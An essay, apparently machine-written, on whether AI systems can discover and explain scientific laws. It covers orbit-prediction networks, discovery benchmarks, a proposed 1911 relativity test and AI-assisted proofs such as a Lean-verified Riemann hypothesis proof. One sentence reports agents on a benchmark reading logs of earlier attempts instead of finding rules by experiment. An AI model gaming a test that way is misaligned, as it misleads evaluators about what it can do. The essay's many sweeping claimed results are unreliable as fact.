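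Kepler could predict orbits well too. Newton added a small set of quantities (the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies) from which one can calculate much else, including forces. Vafa and colleagues call these quantities the state. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would rely on the state when learning something new.

To test this, they invented a quantity that could be calculated from a planet's state with a simple formula, trained the network a little further on 100 examples of it, and looked at how the network predicted other values. They did this for 100 invented quantities, because a few examples fit many formulas and one set of answers can't show whether the network had learned Newton's laws. Across many sets, a network that had learned them should give similar answers for planets in similar states. The network often gave similar answers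 for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

Vafa and colleagues next tested the network on gravitational force. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The network was given the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula that fit its predictions. They repeated the regression on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't include the distance.

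As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true state to a simple program that predicted each force from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so neither the regression nor a shortage of examples caused the network's failure. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits but not for other tasks.

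Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how this happens. They used a network trained to predict moves to reconstruct the board. It often put some pieces in the wrong place, but the mistaken board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned as much about the board as it needed for its task. Likewise, a network can predict orbits without representing a force.

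### Objections to the orbit study

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network couldn't have worked out that mass from the positions. This could have made the force test unfair, but Vafa and colleagues had largely dealt with it. In the test on our solar system they rescaled the forces so that only the changes along each orbit mattered, and in the larger test they supplied two true values for each new system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. Its formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

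The network was also small and had been trained only on coordinates. Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to give the values for the other 440. Most of the results were poor. If someone had thought to calculate the planet's distance from the sun, BACON's rules would find the law from those ten readings by multiplying each one by the distance twice. But the models had to write out hundreds of numbers in one answer, and an agent that could write and run a program would probably do much better.

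In the most interesting reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network that Vafa's team had released. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token. It began training with no information that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001, and it learned this only roughly, so it represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds of points. Because it represented distances so badly, the network could make little use of a law that depends on them.

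Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers on the coordinates as plain numbers, with some random noise added so that small errors didn't build up. What these networks learned depended on how far back they could look. With 100 previous positions, the researchers could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, and the force less well. With only two positions, it was the other way round. This makes sense, because over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

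next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network only has to calculate the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

So a transformer can learn to represent forces, and the original failure was partly due to how the positions were encoded. But Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they knew that two are enough to apply Newton's laws. The networks with the longer window made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favored the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one. Every orbit in their data also had the same central mass, which made the problem easier than the original one. They acknowledge that their networks never output a law and that they found the force only because they knew to look for it. Vafa's probe measures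 whether a network uses information on new tasks, and a network can contain information without using it that way.

### Experiments in invented worlds

An agent built on a language model can choose its own experiments, unlike a network that learns from recorded orbits. Because language models' training data includes Newton's laws, researchers test them on altered laws. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench as a set of 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each based on an altered version of a familiar law. In a gravity task, for instance, the agent sets two masses and a distance, reads off the force, and repeats this until it can submit a formula. The formula has to match the hidden law, not just fit the data approximately. In the hardest tasks, a complicated law operates inside a larger system.

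Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, published scores for three light models in November. They also tested EpiCompass, a program that makes a model record its hypotheses and the experiments that support or contradict each one. The model proposes four hypotheses at a time, chooses one, and reviews the whole record before it submits an answer. This procedure is close to Popper's cycle, with a written record of each step. The table gives the percentage of laws each model got right.

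| Model | Easy laws on their own | Hard laws in complex systems | All tasks | All tasks, with EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4 | 12.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.1 | 3.7 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7 | 7.4 | 37.7 | 53.0 |

Some of the gain came from better criticism. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of runs in which the model recognised conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. Stronger models would presumably score higher, but even a perfect score would not show that a model can work out which variables matter. NewtonBench gives the agent that information, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, and BACON was given it too.

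*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) removes that help. It has 22 worlds with strange physics, such as forces that fade unusually fast, attraction that periodically turns into repulsion, or particles that the agent can't see. The agent releases test particles, watches how they move, and then submits both a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. It passes only if the program's error is below 10% and another language model, using a marking scheme written by experts, scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

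Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds with one attempt and half of them with five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% with one attempt and 36% with five, although its predictions were the most accurate of the 11 models tested. After four rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations didn't. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept revising its explanation as it ran more experiments. Both models did worst where the answer depended on something hidden, such as invisible matter or an extra dimension.

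Yu and colleagues' results on DiscoverPhysics also show that a model can predict more accurately without explaining better. EpiCompass cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error to a tenth of what it was, while the model's average explanation score fell from 0.54 to 0.51. This is good evidence for Deutsch's distinction between predicting and explaining. But Claude Opus 4.7 found and explained unfamiliar laws that its training data couldn't have contained in full, which poses a problem for his verdict on AI.

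In the tests above, the agent knows there is a law to find. For *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invited them to explore, without telling them there was a law to find. In 14 of the 15 versions of the room, one physical law differed from the real one. A run counted as a discovery only if the model's final report gave the altered law correctly and completely and the model's own experiments supported every claim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models succeeded in none.

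GPT-6 Astra's best runs look a lot like conjecture and criticism. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls could have been swapping colours, or each collision could have flipped both. To find out which, GPT-6 Astra knocked two red balls together. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red. In another room, a red ball began to move while the model was holding a different one. GPT-6 Astra set aside its plans to investigate the movement, and found that any push paused a hidden force for a fixed time. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but carried on with what it was doing.

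The marking was strict, so a model could notice something and still score zero. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7% of runs but never adequately supported everything it claimed. GPT-6 Astra showed that certain red balls attract each other in one room, but failed because it hadn't established how the attraction depends on distance. When the researchers told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%. More time didn't help, because it usually stopped after about 40 of its 100 permitted turns. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of reports across all models for imaginary anomalies or unsupported explanations.

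Tests set in invented worlds also need to keep agents from seeing records that could reveal the rules. In June, the British research agency ARIA (2026) described a similar benchmark in which agents with access to logs of earlier attempts sometimes read them instead of working out the rules by experiment.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

In all these worlds, the designers know the answer and have made it simple enough for an agent to find. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a system on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects a system to pass within ten years.

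A machine trained only on texts up to 1911 would already have many of the ideas behind general relativity. Physicists had special relativity, the unexplained shift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's idea that someone in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Nobody had yet combined these and treated gravity as the curvature of space and time. The machine's prediction for the bending of starlight would be a convenient check. In 1911 Einstein calculated that starlight passing the sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds, but general relativity gives about twice that. A machine that only rearranged existing texts would probably repeat the 1911 figure.

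Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, thinks that language models can't pass. In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), he argues that Einstein had too little data to generalise from and couldn't have deduced his starting assumptions, because deduction has to start from assumptions. Einstein must therefore have made what Zahavy calls a jump. The Decoder reports that Zahavy thinks language models can pick the likeliest of several known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis, and could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words, and that they would need to simulate the physical world to do so.

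Nielsen's account of how Einstein found the theory supports Zahavy's point about the data. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives a similar case from special relativity. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel. Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect, while Einstein dropped the ether. Both explanations fitted the result. These cases show that someone has to guess an explanation, but not that a language model can't. The experiments with the coloured balls suggest that one can on a small scale.

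### Models trained on old books

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't work, because later knowledge still affects its answers. Developers have to train a new model from scratch. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*

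Hla told the model about observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. 张 (2026) reports the results in a newspaper article, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. One observation was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which comes close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the thought. It mostly failed, often imitating the phrases of old physics books without connecting the facts. Hla even supplied the lift thought experiment, one of Einstein's most important steps.

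Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. The same article reports that Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on texts from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes correctly answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents are often misdated. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure such leaks with questions about 2,344 dated events. If a model can recall events from after its cut-off date, its training data must include later text. The check works only if the model can also recall events from before the cut-off, because a model that recalls little history would appear free of leaks either way.

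Developers also run short of text. Talkie, one of the largest models of this kind, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, while modern language models learn from trillions. Much of the physics that Einstein read was in German, so an English collection would leave out some of what he knew.

### What a pass or a failure would show

If a machine passed the 1911 test with clean data and no hints, nobody could say that it had found the theory in its training text, which would remove most of the attribution problem. The result would also refute the claim that a system trained mainly to predict text can never create a deep explanation. But the examiners would still have chosen the problem. If they also let the machine write a million theories and then picked the one that looked like Einstein's, they would be selecting the theory using knowledge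 that nobody had in 1911. To pass convincingly, the machine would have to choose its own best theory and defend it against the rivals. It should also derive the correct bending of starlight and the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit.

We would learn much less from a failure. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find general relativity, though they could certainly create explanations. Elon Musk made a related objection, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, that the test sets the bar at superintelligence, well above ordinary human ability. If the small models built so far fail, that may show only that they are bad at physics. Before drawing conclusions from a failure, developers would need to show that the model can solve the hard textbook problems of 1911.

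Easier historical tests would be more informative. Developers could train models with many cut-off dates and ask each one to solve problems that people solved soon after its cut-off, such as why Uranus strayed from its predicted path or why chlorine's atomic weight isn't a whole number. If larger models solved more of these problems when trained on text of the same quality, that would be evidence that the ability to explain grows with ordinary training. If larger models got better at writing in the style of the period but still solved none of the problems, Deutsch and Zahavy would have a much stronger case.

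## AI proofs and human understanding in mathematics

Mathematicians can test AI on questions that nobody has answered, so they don't need old books or invented worlds. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous questions of this kind, and other programs checked the proofs step by step. But a proof can show that a statement is true without explaining why, so solving a problem doesn't necessarily produce an explanation.

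### Two proofs about even numbers

The sum of two even numbers is always even. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* uses this fact to show what proofs are for. Trying a few numbers suggests a pattern, and a proof explains why the pattern must always hold, though some proofs explain this much better than others.

One proof that the sum of two even numbers is even uses last digits. A number is even exactly when it ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. That leaves 25 combinations to check. For example, 2 + 4 ends in 6, and 8 + 6 ends in 4. All 25 sums end in an even digit, which completes the proof, but someone who has checked every case may still wonder why an odd digit never turned up.

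The other proof uses pairs. If you sort each of two piles of socks into pairs with none left over, every sock is still in a pair when you combine the piles. In symbols, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). This shows why the sum is even. The proof also has reach, because the same argument with 3 in place of 2 shows that two multiples of three add up to a multiple of three. You can't adapt the first proof that way, because a number's last digit doesn't determine whether it is divisible by three (12 is, but 22 isn't).

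### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The same function equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so it contains information about how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers and study where it equals zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of 1/2.

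If the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by more than (√x × ln x) / (8π), once x is above about 2,700. For x equal to a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, and the formula misses the true count of roughly 37.6 billion by only 38,263. Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. They wanted a proof mostly for the ideas they expected it to require. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because solving them seemed to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

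On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, the company's language model. The proof also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. Techno-Science (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks, and that Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start to 6 October, the main breakthrough to 15 November and the generalized result to 16 November.

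Alpöge started from a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler problem of the same kind. Stepanov wanted an upper limit on the number of solutions, N, that an equation can have in a finite number system. He constructed a polynomial of degree D that has a zero at every solution, and he made each zero count at least m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros when counted this way, so N can't exceed D/m. He showed that each zero counted at least m times by differentiating the polynomial repeatedly.

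Whole numbers have no derivative, so this step doesn't carry over to Riemann's problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge used a long chain of transformations instead, and that Claude worked out how long to make it. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), the links are theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and Claude suggested using √X of them, where X is a quantity in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He also admitted that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics involved. He took his account of Claude's part from a machine-written summary, and said it might make no sense.

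### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published a four-page note and a formal proof of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, written in the language Lean. He did not publish a proof in ordinary prose. A machine had drafted one, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and he considered it unreadable. He told readers he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* adds that he felt guilty about delivering the result without an explanation.

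A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against a few logical axioms. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis could still go wrong in three ways: the kernel may have a bug, the proof may contain an extra assumption, or the statement it proves may not be the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers guard against kernel bugs by writing several kernels in different languages, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

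Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked for all three. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that every file compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems rest on. Sutherland confirmed that the statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Within a day, the non-profit that develops Lean declared full confidence in the proof.

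Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Six kernels accepted the compact edition. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading the original would take more than 16 years, while reading the compact edition would take less than a month. A reader could confirm each line without knowing what the argument was about, much as someone could check all 25 sums of last digits without understanding why the result holds.

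Rubinstein has gone furthest towards a readable account. With help from Claude and two other AI systems, he wrote a working guide to the proof for the zeta function alone. The first version, of 164 pages, came out the day after Alpöge's announcement, and a second, of 265 pages, came out a day later. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates, which it proves using published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which has a complete readable proof yet. Lean has verified the theorem, but anyone who wants to follow the whole argument still has to trust the Lean files for the hardest part.

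### What kind of knowledge is it?

Mathematicians can do a lot with the fact that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true, even without an explanation. Many had proved theorems that assume the hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption. For example, in 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a test of whether a number n is prime. A later version checks every whole number up to 2(ln n)² as a possible witness that n is not prime, or about 106,000 numbers if n has 100 digits. If the hypothesis holds and none of them is a witness, n is prime. Programmers can now rely on this test without knowing anything about theta lifts.

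Popper would have called the Lean files knowledge. In *Objective Knowledge* he argued that a table of logarithms contains knowledge even if a computer printed it and nobody ever reads it. It is harder to say whether the files contain explanatory knowledge. They may contain an idea, like sorting socks into pairs, that would show why the zeros lie where they do and would work on other problems too. Or the argument may be closer to checking last digits on a vast scale.

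The outline suggests that there is an idea to find in the proof. Alpöge and Claude carried a method from one area of mathematics into another where it had seemed unusable, the sort of new connection Tao expected. Héctor Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, expected more, though the checks were not yet complete. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he compared a correct and understood proof to a Rosetta Stone, because it would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. His condition that people understand the proof matters because, according to Understanding AI, the original is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas that would help elsewhere.

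As written, the original proof doesn't meet Deutsch's standard that a good explanation is hard to vary. The compact edition is less than a two-hundredth as long, so most of the original lines weren't needed and could have been different. But this is a fault in how Claude and Alpöge wrote the proof down, and the underlying method could still be a good explanation. Shortening the proof doesn't identify that method, since a program can shorten a proof by removing repetition.

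The result helps with Deutsch's attribution problem. Alpöge chose the starting point and supplied part of the central idea, so he deserves much of the credit. But he can't have supplied arguments he doesn't understand, and no earlier text contained the whole proof. Deutsch could say, as he could of AlphaEvolve's matrix method, that Claude only applied existing techniques to a question a person had asked, but the same is true of much human mathematics. The result doesn't settle whether AI could pose a question as good as Riemann's.

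Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a draft of about 900 pages in which Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher there, also tries to prove the generalized hypothesis. Masullo worked on it for twelve years without AI. His situation is almost the reverse of Alpöge's, because he presumably understands his argument but had no Lean version to show that it is correct. Mathematicians were still working through the draft in late November.

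### Short answers can be opaque too

The Riemann proof is long and hard to understand, but a result from July 2026 shows that a very short answer can also be puzzling. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its general form, is about functions built from polynomials that move the points of a space around. The conjecture is that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, which means the function never squashes or folds the space near any point, then another polynomial function can move every point back.

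Using an earlier Claude model, Alpöge found a function in three dimensions that disproves the conjecture. The formula fits in a single social media post, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. A student can work out that its determinant is always −2 and that it sends some different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. This calculation shows that the conjecture is false, but not how anyone could have thought of the function or whether there are others like it.

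People worked out the explanation afterwards. On 31 July, the mathematician Shuhong Gao posted a paper with further examples, a way to construct them in every dimension above two, and a geometric account of why the functions can't be reversed, as described in Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يقود إلى مثال يهز "حدسية جاكوبيان" الرياضية بعد 87 عامًا* (2026). Gao's explanation had more reach than the original formula, which answered one question, because it gave other mathematicians a method for making new examples.

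Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem, by contrast, was a short paper that people could read. A linear operator moves the points of a space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every operator multiplies some nonzero vector by a number, so the line through that vector is invariant. With infinitely many dimensions, there may be no invariant line. For example, the shift, which turns the sequence (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, c, …), has no invariant line, but the sequences that start with 0 form an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

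In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page counterexample by Claude to the invariant subspace problem (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (Chip.pl, 2026) describes how Claude took a series of ever larger finite-dimensional spaces, with operators that reduce every point to zero if applied often enough, joined them together, made small adjustments, and took the limit. Each finite space has invariant subspaces, and these subspaces all disappear only in the limit. Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed it and improved its presentation. Claude also wrote a Lean proof, which three kernels accepted in a test described in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026).

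People were even quicker to improve on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which n variables must be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that any method needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, with a Lean proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

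Claude had also written readable mathematics about the zeta function before. In August it raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. So AI doesn't always produce unreadable mathematics, and the Riemann proof may be the exception because it is so long and its author published it so early.

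### The Fields medallists' declaration

Two months before Alpöge's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, protested against the way AI companies were using their subject. Tao (2026) posted the declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on 11 September. That week, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Howlett (2026) points out in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

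The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems was always a proxy for conceptual understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. If companies produce answers faster than people can discuss and simplify them, the number of solved problems is no longer a good measure of how much anyone understands.

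A month earlier, Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) had divided the process into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory. AI has sped up the first two far more than the rest. Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. This happened within three months, although he had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

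In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that understanding can come after the proof. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that no individual can absorb some of the longest human proofs. A whole community might have to interpret what an AI system produces and, in the process, decide what is worth understanding. Nguyen also calls understanding a luxury in some sense, since people can use a truth without it.

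In the second reply on the same page, M. Levent Doğan of LMU Munich criticizes mathematicians more than the companies. He agrees that knowing that a theorem is true differs from knowing why, but says universities have long hired and promoted people by counting their papers. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

Gao's work on the Jacobian conjecture and the simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis support Nguyen. The Riemann proof is only two weeks old, so it is too soon to treat it as evidence against him. But calling understanding a luxury goes too far. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that nobody can separate understanding from usefulness, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. The bare fact is enough for Miller's test for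 primes, but Miller had to understand a good deal of number theory to see that the fact would be useful.

*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) argues that mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it out, so they would lose something essential if machines wrote the papers and people only digested them. It adds that when Tao posted an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, he disclosed that he was reporting thoughts an AI had generated while he wrote the post. This may be bad news for mathematicians who hoped to specialise in explaining, but it is evidence that AI already does some of that work. Tao considers the models' record mixed. He finds that they often spend too long on trivial steps and too little time on new ones, and that very smooth writing can hide the places where a reader should slow down.

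### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Long before mathematicians did, chess players had to learn from a machine that couldn't explain itself. AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wanted to find out whether people could learn some of its knowledge. According to 72news.ru, which summarises an extract from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins, Kim had shown in 2018 that popular methods for interpreting neural networks didn't really explain how they work. She then gave up on describing a whole network and tried to pass on parts of its knowledge to people.

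Kim and her colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that seemed new to human players. They tried to teach each concept to a weaker network and kept those it could learn. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the purpose of AlphaZero's moves.

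Four players are too few to show how well the method works in general, and some of the improvement could have come from luck or from getting used to the puzzles. The grandmasters also learned from examples, and nobody explained to them why the moves were good. Kim acknowledges that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, and that scientists would hardly be satisfied with solving problems if they couldn't explain their method to colleagues. Still, the study is encouraging because it suggests that some of the knowledge in a network is new to experts and that they can learn it.

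### Physics that nobody can follow

Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions to physics problems that physicists can't understand. He considers this unacceptable because the purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he hopes for tools that break an incomprehensible solution into pieces small enough for people to follow, and he thinks neural networks might do this themselves. Rubinstein's guide, with its thirteen separate hypotheses, is an early attempt at something similar in mathematics.

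Jeannot (2026) suggests in *The Industrialization of Research* that scientists could end up with theories that predict experiments extremely well but that nobody can argue about, extend or explain. Jeannot compares this to chess, where players trust an engine's moves because the engine wins. Scientists might then need AI both to propose theories and to interpret them. A more optimistic essay in *Nautilus* also uses chess as its example, but points out that grandmasters now use engines as coaches and that more people play than ever before. It suggests that scientists might likewise spend their time working out what the machines' results mean.

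Deutsch thinks humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood, and that only a shortage of time or memory can stop them. Computers can help with both, as Sernau's compression did. If Deutsch is right, mathematicians can come to understand an unreadable proof with more work, and Krenn's tools should be possible. But his claim sets no limit on how long that work will take, and AI may produce new results faster than people can understand them.

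Such a delay is more dangerous in physics than in mathematics. Lean can check a proof that no human follows, and the theorem stays true while people study it. No program can confirm a theory of nature this way, because the theory may fit every experiment so far and fail the next one. Physicists who know why a theory works can often predict where it is likely to break down, but with a theory they don't understand, they would have to wait for it to fail.

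## Theories proposed with AI in the empirical sciences

A theory may be false even if physicists work out its consequences correctly. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a competition at the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, showed that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc would have a bright spot at its centre. Poisson thought this was absurd. His derivation was correct, but it couldn't show whether the spot existed. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and saw the spot.

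A theory of nature has to say what exists, and it has to survive experiment. Fresnel said that light is a wave in the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether, but his calculations of shadows still work. AI systems are now very good at derivations like Poisson's, but it is less clear how much they contribute to proposing what exists and testing those proposals.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

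Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bangalore, gave an AI model a problem that he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), so he and a colleague set out to build a proper test. *TheoPhysEval*, by Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), describes the resulting 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A leading specialist could typically solve one in a day or less without AI, but physicists from neighbouring fields would need much longer.

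One of the problems is to calculate the Page time of a certain black hole, roughly the time after which information starts to come back out. Raju and others had published a similar calculation for a universe with five dimensions, and this problem is set in four. A solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that handles the points where the equations break down. This took Raju about a day.

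With web search and other tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search, both solved 46, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the literature.

At first GPT-6 Astra's score appeared to be closer to 90%. The researchers showed it the human solutions to find out where it had gone wrong, and it pointed out subtle errors in those solutions, which the experts then corrected. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now uses GPT-6 Astra to check one of his old papers every day, unwire.hk reports, and it comments on nearly all of them. Raju doesn't plan another set of problems, because the contributors have already supplied the hardest ones they could.

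None of this required the model to propose a theory. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist uses known techniques to extend a known result. Before such a calculation can be done, someone has to construct a theory, think of a good question about it, and find a calculation that would answer it. People had already done all of that for the black hole problem. John Sous, a physicist at Yale, makes a similar distinction in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* He expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult, but says that interesting physics starts when someone meets something confusing and builds a model to explain it.

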